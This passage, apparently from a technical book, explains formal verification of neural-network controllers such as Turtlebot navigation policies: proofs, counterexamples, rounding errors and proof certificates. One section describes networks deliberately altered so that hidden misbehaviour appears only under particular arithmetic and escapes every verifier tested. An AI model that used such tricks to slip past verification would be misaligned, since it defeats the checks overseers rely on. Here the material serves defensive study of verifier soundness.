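Most of the controllers in the previous section were trained with methods other than deep Q-learning. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) verified 260 policies trained with Double DQN and compared them with 520 trained with two other methods. Each policy steers a Turtlebot 3, a wheeled research robot less than 20 centimetres long, past obstacles to a target. The robot has no map of the arena. Its inputs are the direction and distance of the target and readings from seven laser beams (lidar). The beams are spaced 30 degrees apart and measure the distance to the nearest object in front and to the sides, up to one metre away.

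The network takes these nine numbers as input, has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each and scores three actions: move 5 centimetres forward, turn 30 degrees left on the spot, or turn 30 degrees right. An earlier design for the same task had layers of 64 nodes and five actions. Amir's team chose the smaller one because it performed about as well and was easier to verify.

During training, the robot earned a reward for progress towards the target, +1 for reaching it and −1 for a collision. The researchers trained policies with Double DQN, PPO and Reinforce (a basic policy-gradient method), using 52 random seeds for each. For every seed they kept five versions of the network with different amounts of training, giving 260 policies per method. All 780 had a success rate of at least 96% during training. For verification, the Reinforce and PPO policies always took the action with the highest output.

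### Encoding collisions and loops

The three collision properties forbid the robot to drive forward when an obstacle is close and it could turn instead. Let x₀ to x₆ be the lidar readings from left to right, with 1 standing for one metre, x₇ the direction of the target and x₈ its distance. The scores for forward, left and right are y₀, y₁ and y₂. The query for an obstacle straight ahead is:

0.135 ≤ x₃ ≤ 0.185

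0.2 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for the other six beams

0 ≤ x₇ ≤ 1 and 0.2 ≤ x₈ ≤ 1

y₀ > y₁ and y₀ > y₂

The lidar sits at the centre of the robot, so the robot's body keeps every obstacle at least 0.135 away from the sensor. An obstacle at 0.185 is one forward step from contact. The other six readings are at least 0.2, which leaves the robot room to turn. For the left and right collision properties, the close reading is instead x₂ or x₄, from the beams 30 degrees to either side.

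In the actual runs, Amir and colleagues also required forward's score to exceed the score of each turn by more than a set margin, which was 0.042 for Double DQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. The margins differ because the three methods produce scores on different scales. The researchers recorded about 4,000 decisions per method and set each margin so that the best score led the second best by less than that amount in three quarters of them. An UNSAT answer therefore does not rule out violations with leads smaller than the margin, even though most ordinary decisions have leads that small.

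A robot that keeps turning on the spot never collides, so the other three properties rule out turning loops. In an alternating loop, the robot turns right and then left, which brings it back to its starting direction. The network has no memory, so the robot repeats these two turns forever. In a left or right cycle, it makes twelve turns in the same direction, which add up to a full circle. The robot turns by exactly the angle between two beams, so sliding windows can link the successive lidar readings. Every reading must be at least 0.2, so the robot is never boxed in.

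A collision query has 32 ReLUs, and Marabou usually answered it within seconds. Checking for an alternating loop requires two copies of the network and usually took minutes. Checking for a full cycle requires twelve copies, with 384 ReLUs in total, and usually took a few hours.

### Results for 780 policies

Checking six properties on each of 780 policies required 4,680 queries, each limited to 12 hours and 2 GB of memory. The table gives the number of policies with a violation (SAT) and the number with a proof that the property holds (UNSAT). Where the two add up to less than 260, the remaining queries ended without a verdict.

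| Property | Double DQN: SAT / UNSAT | Reinforce: SAT / UNSAT | PPO: SAT / UNSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left collision | 259 / 1 | 255 / 5 | 196 / 64 |
| Forward collision | 248 / 12 | 254 / 6 | 197 / 63 |
| Right collision | 258 / 2 | 252 / 8 | 207 / 53 |
| Alternating loop | 260 / 0 | 145 / 115 | 214 / 45 |
| Left cycle | 56 / 77 | 5 / 185 | 26 / 198 |
| Right cycle | 56 / 61 | 120 / 97 | 30 / 198 |

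Every Double DQN policy violated at least one collision property and could also enter an alternating loop. Among the other policies, 256 from Reinforce and 236 from PPO violated a collision property. Only two of the 780 policies, both from PPO, passed all six checks.

About 10% of the queries timed out, all of them about full cycles. For Double DQN, more than half of the cycle queries had no verdict, so the true number of policies with such cycles could be much higher than the number in the table.

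Of the Reinforce policies' 125 cycle violations, 120 were cycles to the right. The sensors and the reward are symmetric between left and right, so this bias probably arose by chance or from the arenas used in training.

### Why successful policies fail the checks

Almost all the policies with a 96% success rate have violations. These results are compatible because the success rate describes the situations that the robot met in training, whereas a SAT answer needs only one violating input anywhere in the region. The study did not measure how much of the region violates each property, so a policy that misjudges one odd arrangement of obstacles counts the same as one that drives into every obstacle it gets close to.

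A 96% success rate also means that up to one episode in 25 failed, and some of those failures may have been collisions of the kind the queries describe.

Many of the inputs in the collision queries are unusual, though. If the robot faces a flat wall 0.185 metres ahead, the neighbouring beams hit it at 0.185 / cos 30°, or about 0.214 metres, which the precondition allows. But once the wall is closer than about 0.173 metres, these beams read less than 0.2 and the query excludes the case. The query covers a closer obstacle only if it is narrow enough to miss the neighbouring beams, like a table leg. A robot that normally turns away from obstacles much earlier rarely sees such readings, so the network has had little training on them.

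The query also lets the seven readings vary independently. Amir and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles. That is a good reason if the robot may end up anywhere, but many of these arrangements will never occur in a particular warehouse, so a policy that fails the check might still be safe there.

Rare violations can still matter for a robot that runs for a long time. If one in 100,000 decisions involves a violating input, a robot that makes one decision per second will encounter such an input about every 28 hours.

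Evidence on where violations lie comes from policies trained with methods other than Q-learning. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of agents with PPO and TD3 on a grid game and robot navigation. They found that inputs leading to wrong decisions can be concentrated in small regions, where ordinary testing is unlikely to find them. These regions also moved unpredictably during training. The same may well be true of Q-networks, but these experiments did not include any.

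### Differences between the training methods

PPO did best on collisions, with 600 of its 780 queries returning SAT, compared with 765 for Double DQN and 761 for Reinforce. But more PPO policies than Reinforce policies had alternating loops. Amir and colleagues conclude that PPO policies were more robust in unusual situations, but caution that this does not necessarily make them better at the task.

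These results do not establish a general ranking of the three methods, because all 780 policies have the same small architecture and learned the same task, with one set of training parameters per method. For example, Double DQN had a replay memory of only 5,000 steps. It also had to estimate long-run rewards with a single network of 32 ReLUs, whereas PPO used one network of that size to choose actions and another to estimate rewards. A larger Q-network or replay memory might have produced fewer violations. The 260 policies per method are also not fully independent, because they come from only 52 seeds.

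The five versions per seed show whether a policy keeps a good property as training continues. In 21 cases for Double DQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO, one version provably had no full cycle in a given direction but a version with more training did. The low number for PPO is unsurprising, since PPO limits how much each update changes the policy. For Double DQN, more training can break a property that an earlier version satisfied, even though the success rate stays high.

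### Searching with gradients instead of a solver

Following gradients towards a violation, as SuperSimple does, takes less computation than running a solver. Amir and colleagues ran the Basic Iterative Method, a common attack of this kind, on all 2,340 collision queries. The attack started at the centre of the allowed region, took 40 steps of size 0.01 and had to reach the same margin as the solver.

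| Training method | Violations found by the attack | Violations found by Marabou | Share found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 405 | 765 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 671 | 761 | 88% |
| PPO | 345 | 600 | 58% |
| Total | 1,421 | 2,126 | 67% |

The attack missed a third of the violations. The solver found almost the same number of collision violations for Double DQN policies as for Reinforce policies, but the attack found far fewer for Double DQN. Using an attack to compare training methods can therefore give misleading results if the attack works better on some networks than on others.

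A stronger attack would probably have found more. This one started only from the centre of each input's range and took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could move an input by at most 0.4. That is just enough to take a lidar reading from 0.6 to either end of its range, but too little to do the same for the direction of the target, which ranges from 0 to 1. No attack can prove that a property holds, so the 214 UNSAT answers on collisions required a verifier.

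### Choosing a policy and trying it on the robot

A policy can avoid collisions by being too cautious. A robot that keeps far from every obstacle may take long detours or never reach a target next to one. Amir and colleagues therefore measured how close an obstacle straight ahead could be before a policy would no longer move forward in any situation they allowed. They searched between 0.18 and 1 metre, halving the range with each query until they knew the distance to within a centimetre.

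The two policies that passed all six checks differed widely. One may move forward when the obstacle is just over 0.42 metres away, while the other never does so when it is closer than 0.88 metres, near the limit of its lidar. Success rates gave no basis for choosing among the 780 policies, but these checks identified one as the best choice.

The researchers also ran flawed policies on a real Turtlebot and report that the robot showed the unwanted behaviour the solver had predicted. They don't say how many counterexamples they tried or how many failed to reproduce. The tests therefore confirm that some violations are real, but they don't show what share of the 2,126 collisions would happen on the physical robot.

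Loops may be easier to disrupt than collisions because they continue only while the robot's sensor readings repeat. In one simulation, a Turtlebot kept alternating between right and left turns. When an obstacle was added 30 degrees to its left, it avoided the loop and reached the target.

### Perfect scores with a violation

The Turtlebot policies were successful but not perfect. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, verified a DQN policy with a perfect test record on Cartpole, a task that requires balancing a pole on a moving cart. The policy, a network with two hidden layers of 256 nodes, scored the maximum 500 points in each of 100 test episodes, making about 50,000 decisions without dropping the pole.

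Verification nevertheless showed that the policy broke a simple rule. If the cart is near the left edge and moving right while the pole leans far to the right, the controller should push the cart to the right. A policy that balances well may never let the pole lean that far, and even if it does, one wrong push might not make the pole fall, which is probably why the tests did not reveal a problem. The rule describes a sensible reaction to a single situation, so breaking it is weaker evidence of danger than driving into an obstacle.

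In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. A DQN policy for this task also broke its rule, which was not to accelerate left when the car is moving right at high speed at the bottom of the valley.

Yang and colleagues then trained new policies with Reintrainer, their method that alternates between training and verification. When a policy fails a rule, Reintrainer searches for the strictest weakened version that the policy satisfies. The distance between the original rule and the weakened one helps determine how heavily the reward penalises violations in the next round of training. The process repeats until verification proves that the policy satisfies the original rule.

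The new policies satisfied both rules without losing performance. The Cartpole score was again 500 in every episode. On Mountain Car the average was −101.9, compared with −103.8 for ordinary DQN, a small difference given that scores varied by 7 to 9 points between episodes. Trainify, an earlier method that also uses counterexamples during training, matched the perfect Cartpole score but satisfied neither rule.

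### Training on counterexamples

The solver's counterexamples can also serve directly as training data. *Introspection Learning* (Serrano and Warren, 2019) reports a test of this with Double DQN on the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander. The network takes eight inputs, such as position and speed, and has two hidden layers of 32 nodes. Its activation function is the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve, so the researchers used dReal, a solver that accepts such functions. UNSAT answers from dReal are reliable, but a SAT answer can be a false alarm. Running the network once on the supposed counterexample shows whether it is real.

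The queries looked for states to the side of the landing zone in which the agent would move further away. Every 100 episodes, the researchers ran queries on many small regions and added the counterexamples to the replay memory as failed landings with a reward of −100. They stopped once the agent's average reward was high enough. With this addition, the agents solved the task after 893 episodes on average. Ordinary Double DQN did not, on average, solve it within the limit of 500,000 steps.

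Serrano and Warren then verified 20 agents of each kind at four points during training, with ten seconds per query. They used some of the regions from training as well as a different selection:

| Training | Regions checked | UNSAT | SAT | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | Regions from training | 6.3% | 68.1% | 25.6% |
| Double DQN with counterexamples | Regions from training | 24.0% | 42.1% | 34.0% |
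| Double DQN | Different selection | 83.3% | 1.4% | 15.3% |
| Double DQN with counterexamples | Different selection | 85.3% | 0.6% | 14.2% |

Training on counterexamples reduced violations mainly in the regions the solver had searched. The choice of regions made a much larger difference than the training method. For ordinary Double DQN, the share of SAT answers (violations) was 68.1% for one selection of regions and 1.4% for the other. The share of violated queries is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the queries.

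These percentages also can't be compared with the Turtlebot counts, because the Turtlebot policies had all learned their task, while the Lunar Lander figures include agents early in training and agents that never solved the game.

A game with few states can be checked without a solver. In Cliff Walk, an agent must cross a small grid without falling off a cliff, and the researchers could check its choice in every square beside the cliff after each step of training. With ordinary Double DQN, they counted an average of 29,501 choices across all these checks that would have taken the agent off the cliff. When the agent also trained on these mistakes, the average fell to 112, and the agent solved the game slightly sooner, after 208 episodes instead of 229.

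In Lunar Lander, however, the agents trained on counterexamples tended to have more UNSAT results early in training than at the end. Like some of the Double DQN policies for the Turtlebot, they had stopped satisfying some properties. Serrano and Warren suspect that this happened in states the agents no longer reach, since the agents were very good at landing by then.

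## What an UNSAT answer guarantees

Let N be the network with its frozen weights, P the precondition and B the forbidden behaviour. If the solver is correct, an UNSAT answer proves the following:

for every real-valued input x, if P(x) holds, then B(N(x)) does not hold

An UNSAT answer for the robot's property A guarantees that the property holds for every pair of real numbers with d between 0 and 0.2 and u between 0.5 and 1. The guarantee applies only to the property as encoded, and it is vacuous if no input satisfies the precondition. A query over k decisions covers only those k decisions unless an induction proof extends the guarantee.

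An UNSAT answer proves a statement about a mathematical function. A deployed controller also has sensors, software and a processor, and the robot can crash despite a correct proof if any of these differs from what the engineer assumed.

### From the function to the robot

The precondition has to cover the states the robot meets in use. Suppose the operator fits a better distance sensor, whose uncertainty u never exceeds 0.3. Property A was proved for u of at least 0.5, so none of the new readings lie in the verified region. At d = 0.2 and u = 0, go scores 0.4 and wait scores 0.3, so the robot drives forward. A run-time check of whether each input satisfies the precondition would detect that these readings are outside the verified region.

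The inputs must also represent what the encoding assumes. In the query, d is the distance divided by 5 metres. If a software update passes the distance to the network in metres, an obstacle one metre away gives d = 1 instead of 0.2. With u = 0.5, the robot then drives towards it. The sensor can cause the same problem. If it fails to detect a glass door half a metre ahead and measures the wall three metres away, the network receives d = 0.6. The network may correctly choose "go" for that reading, and the robot then hits the door.

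The guarantee applies only to the weights that were verified. Engineers often quantise a network, storing its numbers in a coarser format to save memory or energy. Suppose the requirement is to wait whenever d is at most 0.14. The original robot satisfies it, because go scores at most 0.28 there and wait scores at least 0.3. If the coarser format allows only multiples of 0.25, the constant 0.3 becomes 0.25, and the robot goes at d = 0.14 and u = 0. Retraining can also break a property, as it did for some of the Double DQN policies on the Turtlebot. After either change, the engineer has to run the query again on the new weights.

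### Real numbers in the proof, rounded numbers in the controller

Even with identical weights, the running network computes a slightly different function from the one the solver checked. Processors usually work with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits, and round the result of each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Every neuron adds up a list of products, and the order of the additions can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

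Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether such differences can contradict a verifier's result. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs. For each classifier, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had verified as robust and adjusted the brightness until the proof only just succeeded. They then searched the verified neighbourhood for an image that the running network classified differently. They did this with five implementations of the network's convolutions, giving 320 cases, and found such an image in 82. One fast but less accurate implementation accounted for 32 of the 82, though it was used in only 64 cases.

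These figures don't estimate how often a proof fails on ordinary inputs, because Jia and Rinard deliberately worked at the edge of what the verifier could prove. Away from that edge, one action's Q-value usually exceeds the others by far more than the rounding error. But a safety proof is supposed to cover the edge as well, and in each of the 82 cases they found an input that the verifier had ruled out.

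A margin between the Q-values, as described earlier, closes this gap only if it exceeds the largest possible rounding error. For a sum of n products, standard error analysis gives approximately

rounding error ≤ n · ε · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

where ε is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. This holds for any order of the additions. For a neuron with 16 inputs whose products have absolute values adding up to 10, the error is at most about 0.00001. Later layers can enlarge it, so the engineer has to carry the bound through to the outputs. For a small, fully connected Q-network this is feasible, and the result is often far smaller than a useful margin.

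A margin chosen without such a calculation does not guarantee anything about the running network. Jia and Rinard give the example of verifying a neighbourhood of size 0.1 and claiming robustness for 0.09999. They also note that a rounding analysis depends on the implementation, so a faster convolution algorithm or a less precise number format can invalidate it. The margins in the Turtlebot collision queries do not protect against rounding errors either, because they worked in the opposite direction.

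Someone trying to deceive the verifier can make the difference much larger. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-valued output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. They modified a digit classifier so that hidden behaviour appeared only under certain kinds of arithmetic. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another scored 0.11% on a graphics processor when processing images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

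The researchers ran ten configurations of eight verifiers, not including Marabou, on these networks. All ten missed the behaviour that depended on precision. For the behaviour that depended on the order of additions, all ten detected the easiest version, four detected a version of intermediate difficulty, and none detected the hardest. This last failure is partly theoretical, since none of the eight computing environments tested triggered the hardest version.

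A team that trains its own Q-network has little reason to expect a hidden trigger of this kind. The result matters more to a buyer who relies on a proof to accept someone else's network. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help the buyer, because it would only make the statement about the ideal function more reliable.

One remedy is to fix the deployment environment. Szász and colleagues show that simple interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier knows the environment's precision, rounding rule and order of operations, and follows them exactly. Another remedy is to quantise the network and verify the quantised version. If all node values are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the computed sum is off by less than half of s₀s₁, rounding it to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, so the controller computes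 exactly the values used in the proof. Jia and Rinard suggest this approach but note that researchers have studied the training and verification of quantised networks much less than that of unquantised ones.

### Verifiers with bugs

The solver is itself a program and may return UNSAT when a violation exists. In the annual competition, such an error can go unnoticed because the right answers are generally not known in advance. Ladner and colleagues explain that when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A tool that wrongly returns UNSAT therefore keeps its points if no competitor finds the violation.

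Until 2026 the rules also accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so in principle the judges could have had to count one tool's UNSAT and another's SAT as both correct. An UNSAT answer can now be overturned only by a counterexample that exactly meets the specification when the organisers run the network on it.

False proofs have occurred in practice. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query in a set about image-recognising transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

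Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to catch verifiers that wrongly return UNSAT. They chose a random point in the neighbourhood of an input and trained a network to misclassify it while resisting attacks everywhere else. They discarded every planted counterexample that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks with various architectures and activation functions. Any tool that returns UNSAT on one of these queries has a bug. The benchmark also includes queries with no planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume the answer is always SAT.

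The tests exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every query in the version used at the 2025 competition is SAT. Any UNSAT answer is therefore an error and easy to spot, but a developer who knows the set could tune a tool never to return UNSAT on it.

Testing a verifier on problems with planted counterexamples can reveal that it is unsound, but passing these tests doesn't prove that it is sound. A controller's developer also needs to know whether a particular UNSAT answer is correct, and the most direct way to find out is to have the solver justify it.

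### A certificate for an UNSAT answer

An engineer can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample. To make an UNSAT answer checkable, the solver has to record why each case failed, and there can be exponentially many cases. A method that produced a short, easily checked proof for every UNSAT query would show that the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal. Whether they are equal is a major open problem, and they may well not be.

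Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended Marabou to produce proof certificates for UNSAT answers. The certificate is a tree. Each branching point stands for a case split on a ReLU, and each leaf contains a proof that the linear constraints in that case contradict each other.

The proofs at the leaves use Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear constraints. Given a set of linear equations and bounds on every variable, either some choice of values satisfies them all, or the equations can be multiplied by constants and added to produce an equation that is plainly impossible within the bounds. Those constants are enough to prove the contradiction.

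The robot's property A shows how this works. The certificate needs four equations, where s stands for the lead of go over wait:

E₁: z₁ − d + u = 0

E₂: go − 2h₁ = 0

E₃: wait − h₂ − 0.3 = 0

E₄: s − go + wait = 0

The bounds are 0 ≤ d ≤ 0.2 and 0.5 ≤ u ≤ 1 from the precondition, h₂ ≥ 0 because a ReLU is never negative, and s ≥ 0 from the forbidden behaviour. Suppose the solver splits on the first ReLU:

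| Case | Added constraints | Combination of equations | Resulting equation | Smallest possible left side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU 1 active | z₁ ≥ 0, h₁ = z₁ | E₁ | z₁ − d + u = 0 | 0 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 |
| ReLU 1 inactive | z₁ ≤ 0, h₁ = 0 | E₄ + E₂ − E₃ | s − 2h₁ + h₂ + 0.3 = 0 | 0 − 0 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |

In both cases the left side is at least 0.3, so it can't equal 0. Since the ReLU must be either active or inactive, no input satisfies the query. Anyone can confirm this with a few additions, without knowing how the solver found the multipliers. The second ReLU needs no split because the bound h₂ ≥ 0 holds in both of its cases.

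Marabou collects the multipliers while it runs. Simplex only ever adds multiples of equations to one another, so the solver can record how each equation arose from the original ones. It also keeps two lists of multipliers for every variable, one justifying its current lower bound and the other its current upper bound. Some bounds don't follow from linear equations alone. For example, if the output of a ReLU is at most 5, so is its input. The solver stores each such step as a lemma with the name of the rule that justifies it, which must come from a list agreed in advance.

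A separate program, the checker, then goes through the tree and confirms that the root matches the query, that every split covers both cases of a ReLU, that each lemma follows from a permitted rule, and that the multipliers at each leaf lead to a contradiction. The checker doesn't search, and its calculations need no division, which reduces numerical problems. The engineer still has to trust the checker, but it is much smaller and simpler than the solver.

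### What happened when the proofs were checked

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of the 180 queries. The certificates for those answers had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. It accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries.

The other 16 answers were not necessarily wrong, since a rounding error can make the multipliers wrong even when the constraints do contradict each other. The researchers passed the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which found each one UNSAT in less than 20 seconds. The final answers were correct as far as these checks can show, although part of the original justification was not. This suggests that it is practical to use a fast verifier for most of the search and a slower but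 more exact solver for the few leaves that fail.

Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving the query. But Isac and colleagues had to switch off several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds because the certificates did not yet support them. The 5.7% does not include the resulting slowdown. Marabou also simplifies each query before it starts recording, so the checker would not detect an error made at that stage.

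The certificates can become very large because Marabou stores lemmas as soon as it derives them, and many turn out to be irrelevant. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace each contradiction back to the lemmas it depends on and delete the rest. They then look for lemmas that the contradiction uses but does not need. In the first case of the robot's certificate, for example, suppose the original upper bound on d had been 0.4 and a lemma had lowered it to 0.2. Even with the original bound, the left side would be at least 0 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, so the solver could drop the lemma.

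Isac and colleagues compared several versions of the method on six sets of queries. The table gives averages on four of the sets for the version that also accounts for how many other lemmas each deletion would make unnecessary. Proof size is the number of lists of multipliers in a certificate.

| Query set | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking time before | Checking time after | Change in solving time |
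|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s | +8% |
| Turtlebot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | +7% |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s | +20% |
| Digit classifiers | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s | +10% |

For the digit classifiers, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them, which took about 1,278 seconds per query. Deleting lemmas therefore made the greatest practical difference there. Large proofs can also exhaust the solver's memory before it reaches an answer.

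The Turtlebot queries match the earlier collision checks in number and results. Marabou produced a proof for each of the 214 UNSAT answers, 15 of which concern policies trained with Double DQN. Producing these proofs is thus already practical for Q-networks with a few dozen ReLUs.

Verifying larger networks involves a trade-off between speed and checkable proofs, because the fastest verifiers approximate the network and Marabou's certificates don't yet cover that kind of reasoning. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) proposes a certificate in two parts. The solver first merges neurons with similar ranges to obtain a smaller network whose possible outputs include every output of the original. One part of the certificate proves that the smaller network never shows the forbidden behaviour, and the other proves that the merging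 left out no output, so together they prove the property for the original network. This should give smaller proofs, but the paper describes the method as work in progress and reports no measurements.

A checked certificate removes most of the need to trust the solver, but the guarantee still depends on the other assumptions. Isac and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that verifiers treat the network as an ideal mathematical object, so a flawless certificate can still apply to a slightly different function from the one the robot's processor computes.

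### Joining the proof to the laws of motion

An UNSAT answer about the controller, combined with a proof about how the robot moves, proves that the robot never crashes. The earlier queries over several decisions encode the robot's motion in the query as fixed steps. The alternative is to work out which decisions are safe, by hand or with a theorem prover, and use the solver only to check whether the network always chooses one of them.

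Suppose the robot makes a decision every half second, drives at up to 1 metre per second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared when it chooses "wait". The obstacle stands still, and the distance reading is wrong by at most 0.03 metres. Let D be the true distance in metres and v the speed. The robot needs v²/5 metres to stop, so the proof about its motion uses the invariant

D ≥ v²/5

While the robot brakes, v falls by 2.5 per second, so D and the braking distance v²/5 both fall at the rate v. The inequality therefore stays true until the robot stops. While the robot drives, D falls by at most 0.5 metres before the next decision, and at top speed the robot then needs 0.2 metres to stop, so choosing "go" is safe whenever D is at least 0.7 metres.

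To allow for the sensor error, the controller may go only when the reading is at least 0.73 metres, which is d = 0.146 after division by 5. This gives a query with a single decision:

0 ≤ d ≤ 0.146, 0 ≤ u ≤ 1, go ≥ wait

The solver returns UNSAT because "go" scores at most 0.292 in this region and "wait" scores at least 0.3. If the software sets negative readings to 0, every reading too short for a safe "go" lies in the region. The robot therefore preserves the invariant at every moment, including between decisions. If it starts with enough room to brake, it never hits the obstacle, however long it runs.

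After retraining, the engineer repeats only the query. The quantised robot from earlier, whose constant had become 0.25, would fail that query at d = 0.14 and u = 0. If the physical conditions change, the engineer has to revise the proof about the motion. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 0.4 metres to stop from top speed. It may still choose "go" at 0.75 metres, be 0.25 metres away at the next decision, and slide into the obstacle, even though the UNSAT answer remains correct.

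Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, described by differential equations. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use it to prove that a set of control decisions is safe, then derive the query for the network from that proof. If the network passes, the complete system is safe for unlimited time. They applied the method to networks for vertical aircraft collision avoidance, proving safety in some scenarios and finding regions of counterexamples in others.

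Queries derived from physics often contain products of variables, which linear arithmetic excludes. Suppose the robot's network also received the speed v as an input, and "go" meant keeping that speed until the next decision. The robot would then need 0.5v + 0.2v² metres. To avoid the square, the engineer can divide the speeds into short intervals and use the largest required distance in each. For speeds from 0.4 to 0.5 metres per second, that is 0.3 metres. If the query is UNSAT for every interval, the property holds for all speeds. If it is SAT for one, the counterexample may violate only the simplified condition, because at 0.4 metres per second the robot needs only 0.232 metres. The engineer can then divide that interval further and run the query again.

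## What a SAT answer shows

A SAT answer comes with a counterexample, or witness, which proves that the network breaks the property as encoded. For property B, one counterexample is the input d = 0.5 and u = 0.2. It doesn't show whether the robot could ever fail this way. Finding that out requires further checks, starting with those that take the least effort.

### From the solver to the robot

The engineer first runs the input through the deployed network, using the robot's number format and software library. If the scores differ slightly from the solver's and the violation disappears, the likely cause is numerical tolerance. Solvers that use floating-point arithmetic accept solutions that violate constraints by a tiny amount, and the controller also rounds its calculations. For property B, the solver could return the corner d = 0.35, u = 0.2, where the exact scores tie but a program using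 64-bit arithmetic waits. A large difference suggests another fault, such as an outdated network file or inputs in the wrong units.

If a counterexample fails this check, the policy may still violate the property on other inputs, because the solver stopped at the first input it found. The engineer can run the query again with a small margin, such as q_go ≥ q_wait + 0.01, to exclude near-ties.

Next, the engineer checks that the complete control software picks the forbidden action. If it picks another one, the postcondition does not describe the policy's real choice. This happens, for example, if the query compares "go" only with "wait" and the robot turns instead.

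The state must also be physically possible; otherwise, the precondition is too loose. Yang and colleagues tested whether the output of Aurora, a sending-rate controller, stays nearly constant when the ratio of data sent to data received drops slightly below 1, and the solver found a violation. They had chosen this input as an example of abnormal behaviour and note that it cannot occur, because more data would have to arrive than was sent. An engineer who got such a counterexample by accident would add the constraint that the ratio is at least 1 and repeat the query.

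The policy may never reach a state even if that state is possible, as with some counterexamples to induction. Not seeing the state in test runs is only weak evidence that the policy never reaches it, since a push or a new starting position could put the robot there.

The last check is to start a simulator or the real robot in the returned state and run the policy, as Amir and colleagues did with the Turtlebot. If the failure doesn't occur, the environment model may be wrong. Suppose a three-step query assumes that "go" moves the robot 0.2 and returns a crash from d = 0.58 with u = 0. In the replay, the robot moves only 0.18 per step, reaching 0.40, 0.22 and 0.04, and then waits, so the crash was spurious. With the step corrected to 0.18, the query still returns SAT, for example from d = 0.53, where the robot moves to 0.35, 0.17 and −0.01.

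For a single-decision property, a harmless replay can also mean that the controller takes the forbidden action and recovers at the next step. The violation is then real, but the property is stricter than safety requires.

In their study of adversarial inputs, Corsi and colleagues measured how often a policy collides when a simulation starts near a counterexample found for that policy. They used Jumping World, a grid game with noisy position readings, and a navigation task with a simulated Turtlebot.

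| Task and training method | Collision rate in ordinary tests | Collision rate near counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping World, PPO | 0% | 1.1–2.1% |
| Robot navigation, PPO | 1–2% | 17–23% |
| Robot navigation, TD3 | 1–2% | 12–34% |

The ordinary tests in Jumping World covered about 120,000 actions per policy without a collision. In robot navigation, when the other policies started near the counterexamples of one PPO policy, they collided no more often than usual, at rates between 1% and 3%, so these starting states were not simply harder for every policy. Even near its own counterexamples, each policy avoided a collision most of the time.

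### When a counterexample contradicts a proof

A counterexample that passes these checks can overturn another tool's proof. whiRL 2.0 had returned UNSAT for the property that Aurora eventually lowers its sending rate under heavy data loss, but Yang and colleagues found a violation when they checked the same property with their own tool, Reinfier. They report that whiRL's developers confirmed a mistake, and they attribute it to an incorrect encoding of the property. The earlier proof therefore does not support the property as stated in words.

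Reinfier could prove a weaker version, in which the ratio of data sent to data received stays above about 50 instead of 2. It also found a violation of the property that Aurora eventually raises its rate under good conditions, which agrees with the original whiRL counterexample and contradicts whiRL 2.0's later proof.

### The violation rate

One counterexample does not show how common violations are. For property B, the solver could return the same input, d = 0.5 and u = 0.2, if the triangle of violating inputs were a million times smaller, or if the robot drove forward everywhere in the region.

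To measure the extent of the problem, Corsi and colleagues introduced the violation rate in their paper on ProVe. In the notation used above, with precondition P, forbidden behaviour B and network N, it is

violation rate = volume of inputs where P(x) and B(N(x)) hold / volume of inputs where P(x) holds

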